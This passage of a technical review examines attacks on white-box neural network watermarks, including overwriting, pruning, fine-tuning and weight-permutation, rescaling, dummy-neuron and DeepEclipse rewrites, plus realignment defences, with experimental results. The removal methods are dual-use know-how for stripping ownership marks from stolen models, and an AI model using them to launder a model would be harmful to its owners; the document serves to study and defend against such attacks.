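Guo and colleagues calculated a 99.96% chance of a successful reading by assuming an 80% chance for each row and treating the rows as independent. They did not count successes over repeated trials.

### Overwriting

An attacker who tries to overwrite the owner's watermark trains the model with their own watermark loss, and has to know or guess which layer holds the owner's watermark.

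The toy layer from the first section shows how embedding a second watermark can damage the first. After the owner's training, its weights were (0.54, -0.10, 0.15). The owner's key columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) gave 0.44 and 0.05, so both bits were 1. Suppose an attacker wants the key column (1, 0, 1) to give the bit 0. It currently gives 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69, which must fall below zero. Subtracting 0.4 from the first and third weights achieves this and changes the layer to (0.14, -0.10, -0.25). The owner's columns now give 0.04 and -0.35, so the second bit has flipped. The attacker never saw the owner's key, but both marks use the same weights, so a large enough change for one disturbs the other.

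Yao and colleagues gave the attacker the location of the marked layer and 100 epochs of training. They varied λ, the weight on the attacker's watermark loss, from 1 to 1,000. The owner had used λ = 1. When the attacker moved ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with λ = 1,000, the detection rates for the owner's mark were

- NeuralMark: 100%
- Uchida's scheme: 53.90%
- GreedyMark: 49.60%
- VoteMark: 59.37%

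Only NeuralMark was still readable at an attack strength of λ = 1,000. The network learned the new task and the rival mark together, so its accuracy stayed close to 93% at every strength. GreedyMark kept only 51% to 55% of its bits even at weaker settings. It has no secret key to hide its choice of weights, so an attacker can pick the same ones. In the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, VoteMark kept 93.75% of its bits at λ = 100 but only 56.64% at λ = 1,000.

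Raising the learning rate makes overwriting stronger too, but it also harms the model. These are the results for the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, with accuracy in brackets:

| Learning rate | NeuralMark | GreedyMark | VoteMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.60 (71.04) | 48.04 (70.25) | 71.09 (71.11) |
| 0.01 | 96.48 (69.14) | 46.09 (69.25) | 62.11 (68.88) |
| 0.1 | 60.54 (51.88) | 51.56 (51.71) | 56.25 (51.74) |

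Uchida's mark also dropped sharply at a rate of 0.005. An attacker can therefore remove the three older marks and lose a point or two of accuracy. Removing NeuralMark's mark took a rate of 0.1, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

### How a secret choice of weights keeps two marks apart

NeuralMark resists overwriting because the owner and the attacker mostly use different weights. The owner's message, a hash of the key, also serves as a filter. NeuralMark repeats the message along the layer's ordered list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. It repeats this on each shortened list, for four rounds in total on the image classifiers, then averages the remaining weights in blocks and embeds the message in those averages.

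Yao and colleagues illustrate the filter with 16 weights. The owner's message is 1010 and the attacker's is 0110.

- After one round the owner keeps weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. The attacker keeps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15. They share four.
- After two rounds the owner keeps 1, 5, 9 and 13. The attacker keeps 3, 6, 11 and 14. They share none.

Each round discards about half of the list. After four rounds, each side keeps about one weight in 16, so a rival mark overlaps by chance with only about one in 16 of the owner's weights. The attacker can then change the weights in their own mark as much as they like without altering most of the owner's.

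More rounds reduce the overlap but leave fewer weights to average, which makes the mark less robust to other changes. When the model was transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, overwriting left 92.18% of the bits readable with four rounds, 94.92% with six and 89.84% with eight. NeuralMark was also slightly less robust to random pruning with more rounds.

The argument assumes the attacker uses the filter too. An attacker who skips it can train a rival mark into averages taken over the whole layer. This changes every weight in the layer, including those the owner chose, much as in the attack that destroyed Uchida's mark. Hiding which weights carry the mark would then help much less, because the attacker would not need to find them.

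Guo and colleagues also rely on secret positions. They argue, without measuring it, that an attacker who adds a second mark has to choose rows at random, so the second mark barely affects the first. The arithmetic supports this for an attacker who marks only 50 rows, because Llama3-8B's embedding table has more than 128,000 rows and two random sets of 50 would almost never share one.

### Several marks in one model

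Zhang and colleagues designed LineageMark for a chain of developers, each of whom adapts the previous developer's model and adds a mark. Each new developer in effect carries out an overwriting attack without intending to.

LineageMark stores each bit as the sign of a sum over weights chosen by the contributor's key, and requires the sum to be at least 0.5 from zero. If a bit should be 1 and its sum is 0.1, the contributor has to add 0.4, which takes a change of 0.002 to each weight if 200 can be edited, and no training. LineageMark edits only weights that affect the model's output but change little under simulated compression. It also repeats each part of the message in several weight matrices and combines the copies by a vote in which sums further from zero count more.

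Uchida and colleagues tried editing the weights directly, but could make every bit of the watermark correct only by raising their classifier's error. Zhang and colleagues made smaller edits to more weights. When they added the first watermark to OPT-125M, its average accuracy on three common language-model tests fell from 47.51% to 47.50%. After a sequence of three rounds of fine-tuning and four watermarks, it was 47.30%.

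They built such chains for three sizes of OPT model and three subjects: medicine, law and mathematics. In each chain they added a mark, fine-tuned all the weights on new data, added another mark, and so on. They read every earlier mark perfectly at every step. The learning rate was 0.000005, well below the 0.0001 at which the mark began to lose bits in a separate test. In another test, they could read all 12 marks in one model.

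Zhang and colleagues also attacked the finished OPT-1.3B with five forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters, including LoRA, and again recovered all four marks. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the full fine-tuning in the chains, because a mark survives in any weights the attacker doesn't change. Prompt tuning, P-tuning and prefix tuning train extra vectors, BitFit trains only the bias terms, and LoRA leaves the original matrices unchanged unless someone merges the adapter into them.

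For comparison, two other schemes for language models, ELLMark and EmMark, went through the same chains on OPT-125M. After one round of medical fine-tuning, the first mark had a detection rate of 84.4% with ELLMark and 43.8% with EmMark. ELLMark's 84.4% is weaker evidence than it seems, because wrong keys also match often. On the final model, wrong keys matched ELLMark's messages 76.56% of the time on average, and the right keys 80.47%. For LineageMark, the figures were 40.62% for wrong keys and 100% for the right ones.

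Zhang and colleagues then tried 50 wrong keys against each of the four marks, accepting a claim if at least 75% of the bits matched. ELLMark accepted 176 of the 200 false claims. LineageMark accepted one, which is about what chance predicts, since a random 32-bit string matches a given message in at least 24 places about 0.35% of the time. That rate is acceptable for checking a few known contributors but would protect poorly against thousands of strangers. Longer messages would lower it, and Zhang and colleagues also embedded and recovered a 512-bit message.

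### What pruning and fine-tuning did to SEAL

An adapter has relatively few weights for these attacks to change, and a thief gains nothing by destroying it, because setting B' and A' to zero gives back the base model. Oh and colleagues zeroed the smallest entries of the published pair B' and A' in steps, and tried to extract the secret matrix C after each step. They could detect C until they had zeroed 99.9% of the entries, and by then the adapter had lost much of its accuracy on commonsense questions. On LLaMA-2-7B, the adapter has about 56 million entries, so zeroing 99.9% of them leaves about 56,000.

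A detectable trace lasts much longer than a recognisable copy. In the demonstration, zeroing 10% of the entries left the film frame used as C only partly recoverable.

For the fine-tuning attack, they took SEAL adapters for LLaMA-2-7B that they had trained for three epochs, either on commonsense questions or on the Alpaca instruction data. They then trained B' and A' for one more epoch with ordinary LoRA, on the same data or on the other set. The first two rows show the adapters before the attack:

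| Trained on | Further epoch on | Commonsense accuracy | Instruction score (out of 10) | p-value for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | none | 83.1 | | |
| Instructions | none | | 5.81 | |
| Instructions | commonsense | 60.2 | 4.94 | 1.71 × 10^-1171 |
| Commonsense | instructions | 0.24 | 3.56 | 2.81 × 10^-178 |
| Commonsense | commonsense | 82.9 | | 3.86 × 10^-3111 |
| Instructions | instructions | | 3.78 | 9.08 × 10^-6 |

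All four p-values are below the threshold of 0.0005. Only one attack, a further epoch of commonsense training on the commonsense adapter, left a good adapter, and it also left the strongest trace of C. A further epoch of instruction data on the instruction adapter left the weakest trace and reduced the adapter's score from 5.81 to 3.78. Oh and colleagues do not explain why more training on the same data made the adapter so much worse.

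Oh and colleagues ran their attacks at a learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of the rate at which they had trained their plain LoRA adapters for commonsense questions on the same model. The attacks were mild in this important respect, since a thief could use the higher rate, and the results for NeuralMark and LineageMark show how much the learning rate matters.

### What the p-values mean

Oh and colleagues report these p-values without naming the statistic behind them. If it was an ordinary correlation between the extracted entries and the true ones, and all 163,840 entries were independent, each p-value converts into a correlation:

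- commonsense, then commonsense: 0.29
- instructions, then commonsense: 0.18
- commonsense, then instructions: 0.07
- instructions, then instructions: 0.01

On that reading, even the best-preserved copy of C was badly distorted after one epoch. A correlation of 0.29 means that C accounts for only about 8% of the variation in what the owner extracts. Extraction multiplies the suspect update by the pseudo-inverses of B and A, which magnify any change along directions where B or A is weak. A modest change to the adapter can therefore cause a large error in the extracted matrix.

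The same magnification casts doubt on the weakest result, the instruction adapter's correlation of 0.01. A change along one weak direction disturbs many entries of the extracted matrix together, so their errors are probably not independent, and the test has less information than the count of 163,840 entries suggests. If the entries were worth fewer than about 100,000 independent ones, the adapter's p-value would rise above 0.0005 and the mark would count as lost. The other three results are much further from that threshold.

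Controls would settle the question without assuming independence. The owner could run the extraction on many unmarked adapters, or compare the result with the wrong C, and count how often the p-value falls below 0.0005. A sound test would wrongly flag about one unmarked adapter in 2,000. Oh and colleagues report no such trials, which are needed because detection rates alone can mislead. ELLMark's rates seemed to show that its watermark had survived, but Zhang and colleagues undermined that interpretation by trying the wrong keys.

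### Attacks that nobody has run on SEAL

The published removal results for SEAL come from Oh and colleagues themselves. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included it in their comparisons. Oh and colleagues did not report a quantisation test, which would be the easiest to add.

They also did not test a second adapter. People often add several adapters to the same base model, and a thief could train a new one on top of the stolen one and publish the sum. If the new adapter changes the layer by D, the owner extracts

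C_ext = C + B† D A†

The error term contains only the part of D in the directions that B and A use, which number 32 out of 4,096 on each side for a square layer of LLaMA-2-7B. An update in random directions would have less than 0.01% of its squared size there, so C should usually remain detectable. An adapter trained for the same task would probably overlap much more, because it responds to the same inputs. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a related case in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*. Their adapter carries a fingerprint that the owner reads from the model's answers, and they report that the fingerprint withstood both further training and fusion with other models.

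To overwrite SEAL, a thief would retrain the adapter around a rival passport. The thief picks an invertible matrix R and replaces B' with B'R⁻¹. With R in the middle, the product B'R⁻¹RA' equals B'A', so the adapter works exactly as before. The thief then resumes training, alternating R with another secret matrix as the owner did. This amounts to fine-tuning with extra matrices, so the old trace would probably fade at least as fast as in the fine-tuning tests, and the thief would end up with their own passports. Oh and colleagues assume that the thief lacks the original data, but the attacker had it in two of their four fine-tuning tests.

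## Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

With obfuscation, an attacker does not have to choose between erasing the watermark and keeping the model useful, because very many other sets of weights compute the same function as the trained ones.

### Many weights, one function

Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights and adds the products. It then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer through its outgoing weights. An attacker can change three things about a neuron without affecting what the next layer receives.

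- **Order.** If two neurons swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order.
- **Size.** For any positive number λ, ReLU(λx) = λ ReLU(x). If the attacker multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ, the two changes cancel.
- **Sign.** Many networks pass a neuron's sum z through batch normalisation, which turns it into γ(z - μ)/σ + β. Here μ and σ are the average and spread of z over the training data, and γ and β are learned. Flipping the signs of the incoming weights and the bias turns z into -z. If the attacker flips μ and γ too, the result is (-γ)(-z + μ)/σ + β, which is the same as before.

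A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits, and each order allows 2^512 patterns of signs and any choice of sizes. The arrangement that training produces depends largely on the network's random starting values. A watermark that depends on the order, size or sign of particular weights therefore depends on something the network's behaviour does not determine.

The toy layer with weights w = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1) and key columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) gave the message 1, 0. Each weight multiplies the output of one neuron in the previous layer. If the attacker moves the first of those neurons to the end, the weights become (-0.2, 0.1, 0.5).

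- Column (1, 1, 0): -0.2 + 0.1 = -0.1, which is negative, so the bit is 0.
- Column (0, 1, 1): 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is positive, so the bit is 1.

The message is now 0, 1, so both bits are wrong, but the network computes exactly what it did before. Flipping the signs of all three weights would also give 0, 1.

Averaging the filters in Uchida's scheme protects only against reordering the filters of the marked layer. Reordering the filters of the preceding layer shuffles the entries of w, as in the toy example. Lukas and colleagues tried a permutation attack on DeepSigns and concluded that Uchida's mark was immune to it. Yan and colleagues corrected this conclusion in 2022.

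### Order, size and sign

*Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (Yan et al., KDD 2023) describes an attack that applies all three changes at random to every layer. The attack requires a few matrix multiplications and no training, and the attacker does not need to know whether the model carries a watermark.

They tested it on nine published schemes, using the owners' code and settings. In most cases the hidden message was the sentence "this is my signature", which takes 160 bits. The table gives the bit error rate in percent after each change alone and after all three together. Every mark had an error rate of 0 before the attack.

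| Scheme | What the verifier reads | Size | Order | Sign | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | averaged weights | 46.88 | 54.38 | 66.25 | 50.63 |
| RIGA | weights, through a small trained network | 44.18 | 33.66 | 52.03 | 49.78 |
| Greedy Residuals | the largest averaged weights | 2.73 | 47.66 | 51.95 | 52.34 |
| IPR-GAN | signs of γ in an image generator | 0 | 46.88 | 50 | 52.46 |
| Lottery Verification | which weights are zero | 0 | 48.39 | 0 | 48.39 |
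| DeepSigns | average activations | 47.50 | 51.88 | 59.38 | 50.63 |
| IPR-IC | signs in a caption writer's memory | 0 | 48.13 | 50 | 51.25 |
| DeepIPR | signs of γ computed from a passport | 48.28 | 50.43 | 50 | 52.15 |
| Passport-Aware | passport values, through a small network | 22.05 | 50.54 | 44.77 | 51.73 |

Greedy Residuals is the scheme that Yao and colleagues tested as GreedyMark, and DeepIPR is a later version of Fan and colleagues' passports.

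Accuracy did not change in any test, because the outputs did not change. The combined attack left error rates between 48% and 53%. A random guess at 160 bits typically has an error rate within about four points of 50%, so these results look like chance.

Changing the sizes of weights does not affect schemes that use only their signs or positions, such as IPR-GAN and Lottery Verification. Under the thresholds that the same group set in 2023, reordering neurons alone would have removed eight of the nine watermarks. The exception is RIGA, whose error rate after reordering was 33.66%, below the 42.74% threshold for removal.

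Flipping signs alone gave a bit error rate of 66.25% on Uchida's mark, which is too far from 50% to be noise, so a verifier who inverted every bit would match about two thirds of the message. The combined attack leaves no such pattern.

An attacker often has to rewrite only part of the network. Rescaling fewer than 10% of the neurons erased Uchida's mark completely. Lottery Verification hides a QR code in the pattern of zeros of a pruned network. QR codes can correct some errors, but changing about 20% of the neurons made this one unreadable.

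Passports failed even sooner. On a ResNet-18 protected by Passport-Aware Normalization, rewriting one in 16 neurons garbled only 8% of the signature's bits, but the model's accuracy with the owner's passport fell from 72.73% to 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes.

The reason is easiest to see in DeepIPR, which ties the mark to performance to make it harder to forge but thereby makes it easier to break. The verifier computes γ and β from the layer's weights and the secret passport. If the attacker flips the signs of the weights, both values change sign. To preserve the output after batch normalisation, γ should flip but β should not, so the layer wrongly outputs γ(z - μ)/σ - β. Reordering and rescaling cause similar mismatches in the next layer. Accuracy with the owner's private passport dropped from 67.89% to 0.30%, while the thief's copy, which uses the public passport, still scored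 67.94%.

Yan and colleagues add that an attacker could use sign flips to write a watermark as well as to erase one. DeepIPR encodes its signature as a sequence of signs, so an attacker could encode their own name by choosing which neurons to flip, without any training. Yan and colleagues report no test of this attack.

### Neurons that do nothing

In 2023 the same group attacked a different assumption, that the suspect network still has the shape of the original. Yan and colleagues insert dummy neurons, which leave every output of the network unchanged. The crudest kind has only zeros as its incoming or outgoing weights. Anyone who inspects the weights can spot such neurons and delete them, so the paper introduces two better disguised kinds:

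- Neurons that cancel out. The attacker adds a group of neurons with identical incoming weights, so they all produce the same number, and gives them outgoing weights that add up to zero.
- Neurons that split an existing one. The attacker replaces one neuron with several copies that have its incoming weights, and divides its outgoing weights among them so that the shares add up to the original.

To hide the added neurons further, the attacker can draw their weights from the same distribution as the real ones, rescale the neurons and scatter them through the layer. Yan and colleagues ran two standard outlier-detection methods on the altered networks. The methods found neurons with zero weights most easily and split neurons least easily.

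An extra neuron stops most extraction functions from running. In the toy layer, suppose the attacker splits the neuron behind the weight 0.5 into two, with weights -0.3 and 0.8, and puts the second one at the end. The layer's weights are now (-0.3, -0.2, 0.1, 0.8). Each key column has only three numbers, so the verifier cannot multiply it with the four weights. Of the nine schemes tested, only Greedy Residuals could run on a layer of the wrong size.

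A program that stops with an error is weak evidence that a mark is gone, so Yan and colleagues gave the verifier a simple repair called Max-First. It deletes the neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have the smallest average size until the layer has its expected shape. Judging only by the four weights shown in the toy layer, Max-First would delete the neuron with weight 0.1, which is a real neuron. The remaining weights (-0.3, -0.2, 0.8) give -0.5 and 0.6, so the message is 0, 1 instead of 1, 0. Because the key is matched to weights by position, one wrong deletion can move many other weights out of place.

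### What a rescaled error of 50% means

The nine schemes have different thresholds for removal. To put them on one chart, Yan and colleagues multiplied each error rate so that the scheme's threshold became 50%:

rescaled error = measured error × 50% / threshold

The result cannot exceed 100%. Guessing gives a rescaled error of 57% for Uchida's mark, whose threshold is 43.86%, and 72% for Lottery Verification, whose threshold is 34.50%. A rescaled error above 50% therefore means that the mark fails its own test, not that the message is worse than random. For schemes with low thresholds, the message may not even be close to random.

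After Max-First, the rescaled error passed 50% in most cases once the attacker had added fewer than 5% dummy neurons. The accuracy of all nine models stayed the same to the second decimal. Two schemes need a separate comment:

- Lottery Verification's QR code became unreadable after 1% of extra neurons, but only because the size was wrong. Once Max-First had restored the size, the mark held up. Yan and colleagues say that the scheme would have been more robust than the others had its designers handled mismatched sizes.
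- For DeepIPR, the example they print has 50% extra neurons and 51.25% wrong bits.

The thief has to store and run the added neurons. Adding 5% more neurons to every layer adds about 10% more weights, because each weight connects two layers that have both grown. Adding 50% more makes the network about 2.25 times as large.

Dummy neurons also affect methods that compare two models without a watermark. The testing tool DEEPJUDGE measures the distances between the hidden outputs of a suspect model and the original, and treats the suspect as a copy if the distances are small. With any kind of dummy neuron, four of its measurements could not run because the layer sizes differed. After Yan and colleagues trimmed the layers to size, neurons that cancel out pushed all four distances over their limits, one of them to 259.20 against a limit of 1.79. Split neurons left all four under their limits, with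 0.03 on that same measurement, so the trimmed comparison still recognised the copy. Yan and colleagues nevertheless count this as a failure of DEEPJUDGE.

### DeepEclipse and the verifier who looks

*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between passive and active verifiers. A passive verifier learns from the owner which layers carry the mark, follows the scheme's instructions and stops if they fail. An active verifier can inspect the whole model and compute on its weights to undo the attacker's changes. DeepEclipse has a basic version for use against the passive verifier and an advanced one for use against the active verifier.

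The basic version splits a linear layer with weight matrix A into two layers. The attacker picks a random matrix H and a matrix H⁻¹ such that HH⁻¹ is the identity. The first new layer uses AH and the second uses H⁻¹, and since AHH⁻¹ = A, the pair computes what the old layer did. Matrices H with more columns than rows also have such an H⁻¹, so AH can have a different shape from A, and a key made for A no longer has the right dimensions. For a convolutional layer, the attacker can turn a 3 × 3 filter into a 5 × 5 one by surrounding it with zeros, and the output stays the same if the image is padded to match.

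An active verifier can reverse both changes by multiplying the two matrices together or cutting off the zeros. The advanced version therefore merges H⁻¹ into the next layer so it never appears on its own. An activation function normally sits between those two layers, and a matrix generally cannot pass through it unchanged, so the merged network only approximates the original. For convolutions, the attacker fills the border with random noise and rescales the filter. Dividing the next layer by the same factor cancels the rescaling exactly, but not the noise.

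The advanced version harms the model, so Pegoraro and colleagues apply it only to layers they suspect of carrying a mark. To find these layers, they treat each layer's weights as a signal and break it into frequencies. In their plots, the moving average of these frequencies was steadier for marked layers than for unmarked ones. They report no error rate, so it is unclear how reliably a thief could find a marked layer this way.

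### Detection and accuracy under DeepEclipse

Pegoraro and colleagues tested eight schemes that mark a linear layer in a small convolutional network for MNIST handwritten digits. The unmarked network scored 99.8%. "Match" is the share of the message the verifier read correctly, and "none" means extraction could not run. All figures are percentages.

| Scheme | Accuracy, marked | Accuracy, advanced attack | Match, marked | Match, basic attack | Match, advanced attack |
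|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMarks | 99.7 | 98.8 | 100 | none | 37.5 |
| DeepSigns | 96.9 | 96.4 | 100 | none | 43.8 |
| Feng | 91.4 | 88.7 | 98.4 | 42.1 | 44.6 |
| Kuribayashi | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| DeepMark | 99.1 | 98.4 | 100 | none | 41.3 |
| NeuNAC | 99.6 | 97.8 | 100 | 51.2 | 48.1 |
| Sablayrolles | 94.7 | 93.6 | 99.3 | none | 45.0 |
| DeepAttest | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | none | 37.8 |

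The basic attack left accuracy unchanged throughout. For marks in convolutional layers they used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which scored 94.2% without a mark:

| Scheme | Accuracy, marked | Accuracy, advanced attack | Match, marked | Match, basic attack | Match, advanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 91.9 | 89.8 | 99.9 | none | 41.3 |
| DeepMarks | 91.8 | 88.7 | 100 | none | 34.2 |
| Feng | 91.4 | 90.9 | 99.6 | 43.1 | 35.7 |
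| Guan | 91.1 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 36.6 | 24.9 |
| DeepMark | 87.7 | 85.6 | 100 | 42.3 | 40.7 |
| NeuNAC | 93.6 | 91.4 | 95.4 | none | 43.0 |
| Liu | 93.3 | 93.1 | 100 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| Lottery Verification | 93.7 | 92.8 | 100 | none | 31.3 |
| RIGA | 89.4 | 86.7 | 100 | none | none |
| DeepAttest | 92.3 | 90.7 | 100 | none | none |

In 11 of these 18 tests, the basic attack succeeded because the sizes did not match. That defeats a verifier who gives up at the first error, but a court expert who finds a layer of the wrong shape has good reason to look further. The advanced results are more informative. No scheme kept a match above 50%, and the model lost 0.2 to 3.7 points of accuracy.

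Some of the results are weaker than they look. Pegoraro and colleagues describe the match rates as random guessing, but the rates for Kuribayashi's scheme are 19.1% and 23.5%, far from 50%. If these are shares of matching bits, inverting the message would raise them to 80.9% and 76.5%. NeuNAC is a fragile watermark, meant to reveal that a model has been altered, so breaking it shows little about the attack's strength.

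The active verifier in these experiments was also limited to reshaping the altered weights to the size the key required and reading the result, without comparing the suspect model with the original. Pegoraro and colleagues argue that dummy neurons would fail against a verifier who makes that comparison. Yan and colleagues had already conceded in 2023 that a defender with the original model could remove the neurons and recover the mark. The comparison also threatens DeepEclipse, because a verifier who knows A and finds AH in the suspect model may be able to solve for H. Pegoraro and colleagues reply that the attacker could insert more layers to mislead the verifier, but they do not test this.

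### The price compared with removal

The four costs from the first section separate these attacks clearly from pruning, fine-tuning and overwriting:

| Attack | Lost fidelity | Computing | Data | Knowledge of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | usually large before the mark goes | almost none | none | none |
| Fine-tuning | from nothing to several points | training | needed | none |
| Overwriting | a point or two against older marks | training | needed | scheme and marked layer |
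| Order, size and sign | none | a few matrix multiplications | none | none |
| Dummy neurons | none | almost none | none | none |
| DeepEclipse, basic | none | almost none | none | none |
| DeepEclipse, advanced | 0.2 to 3.7 points | almost none | none | none |

The table omits the extra computation needed to run the altered model. Changing order, size and sign adds none, but dummy neurons and extra layers do. The basic version of DeepEclipse raised the small network's running time on its test images from 0.56 to 0.68 seconds, and ResNet-18's from 1.24 to 1.31 seconds.

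The advanced version was slightly faster than the marked model, at 0.51 and 1.21 seconds. Pegoraro and colleagues attribute this to a smaller H, but their proof requires H to have more columns than the original matrix. If H has fewer, HH⁻¹ cannot be the identity, so the layer loses part of its information and the model probably loses some accuracy.

DeepEclipse also claims an advantage over dummy neurons because it does not require the attacker to build a new model. The difference is slight, since splitting a layer in two also changes the architecture.

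An exact rewriting loses no fidelity because it preserves everything that affects the output, but this also means a verifier may still be able to restore the old arrangement. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker can fine-tune or prune the model after rewriting it, which would make recovery harder. That would bring back some of the drawbacks shown in the upper half of the table.

### Transformers

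All three attacks were developed on image models, and none of the papers tested a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Both studies by Yan and colleagues used convolutional classifiers, an image generator and an image-captioning model that combines a ResNet-50 with an LSTM, an older kind of language network. Pegoraro and colleagues used ResNet-18 and the small digit classifier.

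Scaling neurons relies on ReLU or a similar activation function, and Yan and colleagues note that it fails with a sigmoid. With layer normalisation, which transformers use in some form, their method has to scale all the neurons in a layer by the same factor. Shortcut connections add a layer's input to its output, so the attacker has to reorder both in the same way.

But transformers have plenty of freedom of their own. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write the feed-forward part of many language models as

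output = D(f(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G, U and D are weight matrices, f is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Reordering the rows of G and U, and the columns of D to match, changes nothing. Size and sign are free too, whatever f is. Multiplying a row of U by any nonzero number, positive or negative, and dividing the matching column of D by it leaves the output the same.

Attention layers can be rewritten in more ways than ReLU layers. Attention compares words by multiplying two sets of vectors, the queries Q and the keys K (unrelated to a watermark key), to get QKᵀ. If the attacker replaces Q with QP and K with K(P⁻¹)ᵀ for an invertible matrix P, the product is still QKᵀ. P can mix the dimensions freely because no activation function is applied between Q and K, which is impossible between two ReLU layers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative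 AI* (2025), a thesis, finds reorderings at at least four levels of the transformer, as well as rescalings around layer normalisation. For models that encode word positions by rotating pairs of numbers, the thesis limits P to blocks that rotate and scale each pair.

Changes of this kind defeat some ways of comparing language models. Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test for whether two sets of weights share an origin, and it identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. They warn that a thief could probably evade it by reordering the hidden neurons after fine-tuning. They also found output-preserving changes that evade an earlier test by Zeng and others, which compares products of weight matrices. They had to add a step that matches the hidden units before comparing the models.

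Owners can also use such changes to mark a model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes schemes that encode an identity in the choice of a reordering or a rescaling, without degrading the model. An attacker can apply a fresh random reordering, also without degrading it. The thesis argues that combining several kinds of change helps, because an attacker who redoes one leaves the mark in the others. But an attacker can redo all of them, since none of them degrades the model. Guo and colleagues list the scheme by Fernandez and others, which uses such changes, as resistant to scaling and invertible matrices but not to reordering. They list EmMark as vulnerable to all three.

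Their own mark is built on QKᵀ, which the invertible matrices in attention do not change. They report that it survived reordering, rescaling and invertible matrices on all three of their models. To read the mark after a reordering, the owner needs the original model, and restores the order by matching each column of the suspect model's embedding table to the most similar column in the original's.

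## Reading a watermark after the network has been rewritten

An exact rewriting leaves the mark's information in the weights but changes its position, scale or surroundings. The owner can restore the network's old arrangement before applying the key, or choose a mark that does not depend on the arrangement.

### Putting the neurons back in order

The toy layer with weights (0.5, -0.2, 0.1) shows how the repair works. Suppose the three neurons that feed it have incoming weights (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 3). An attacker moves the first neuron to the end, doubles its incoming weights and halves its outgoing weight. The marked layer's weights are now (-0.2, 0.1, 0.25), so the key columns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) give -0.1 and 0.35, and the message becomes 0, 1 instead of 1, 0.

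An owner who kept the original network can match the neurons by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of weights and ignores their lengths. The last neuron, now (6, 8), has a similarity of 1 with (3, 4), 0.6 with (1, 0) and 0.8 with (0, 3), so it belongs first. Its incoming weights are twice as large as before, so the owner doubles its outgoing weight. The layer is again (0.5, -0.2, 0.1), and the message is 1, 0.

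*Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) restores the order this way, one layer at a time. An attacker cannot reorder the network's inputs, so the owner can match the first layer's neurons directly, rearrange the second layer to fit, match that layer, and so on. The method also checks the length of each neuron's weight vector, because cosine similarity ignores scale.

The matching works because different neurons hardly resemble each other. In the image classifier layer studied, each neuron has 2,304 incoming weights, and two random lists of that length typically have a similarity about 0.02 away from zero. Two neurons whose outputs matched after the activation function had a similarity of -0.02. Ranking the neurons by the size of their weights does not require the original network, but the smallest gap between two neurons was about 0.00001, and rounding the weights scrambled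 the ranking before it harmed the classifier.

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, had already proposed a defence against reordering. They identify neurons by their outputs, which do not depend on the order of earlier layers. The steps are:

1. The owner assigns each neuron in the marked layer a code word of 160 bits.
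2. The owner creates 160 artificial inputs. For each one, an optimiser adjusts the input, not the network, until every neuron's output is close to 0 or 2.5, depending on that neuron's bit.
3. The verifier feeds these inputs to the suspect network, rounds each output to 0 or 2.5, and finds the code word closest to each neuron's 160 bits.
4. The verifier puts the neurons back in order and applies the ordinary key.

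After a random shuffle of a layer of 128 neurons, this method put 98.4% of them back in place. The figure was 1.0% with ordinary training images and 2.3% with random noise. Shuffling neurons reduced successful verification to zero for four watermarking schemes on ResNet-18, and realigning them restored it to between 95% and 99%.

Li and colleagues say their code tolerates about 40% flipped bits, but they derived this figure from a necessary condition, which does not guarantee that such a code exists. Any set of 64 words of 160 bits includes a pair that differs in at most 81 places, so no code of this size can guarantee correction of more than 40 flips, or 25%. Rescaling is another weak point because it moves outputs away from 0 and 2.5. Li and colleagues suggest normalising the weights first but report no test of this.

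In *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, Li, Wang and Liew (2023) extend the method to rescaling. They describe reordering and positive rescaling together as multiplication by a matrix with a single nonzero entry in each row and column. They prove that, for ReLU layers with batch normalisation after the activation, no other linear change to a layer's outputs preserves the function in general. The proof does not cover the sign flips from the previous section, which preserve the function when batch normalisation comes before ReLU.

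The NeuronMap defence records each neuron's outputs on a set of inputs, for both the owner's network and the suspect's. For each suspect neuron, it finds the original neuron whose outputs match best after multiplication by some factor. This recovers the neuron's original position and its scale. The owner needs to give the verifier only the inputs and the recorded outputs, not the original model. If the watermark is in the weights, the verifier must also repair the layer before the marked one.

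The experiments covered five verification methods on six networks, including a small transformer and the language model RoBERTa-Large. They compared 20 marked copies of each network with 20 independent models and measured the AUC, the chance that a marked copy scores better than an independent model. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. After the attack on both marked layers, the AUC was at most 0.59 without NeuronMap and 1.00 in every case with it.

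Random noise worked best as input for NeuronMap, although it had failed with a 2021 method. This is probably because the 2021 method rounded each output to one of two values, while NeuronMap compares the full outputs, which contain much more information about each neuron.

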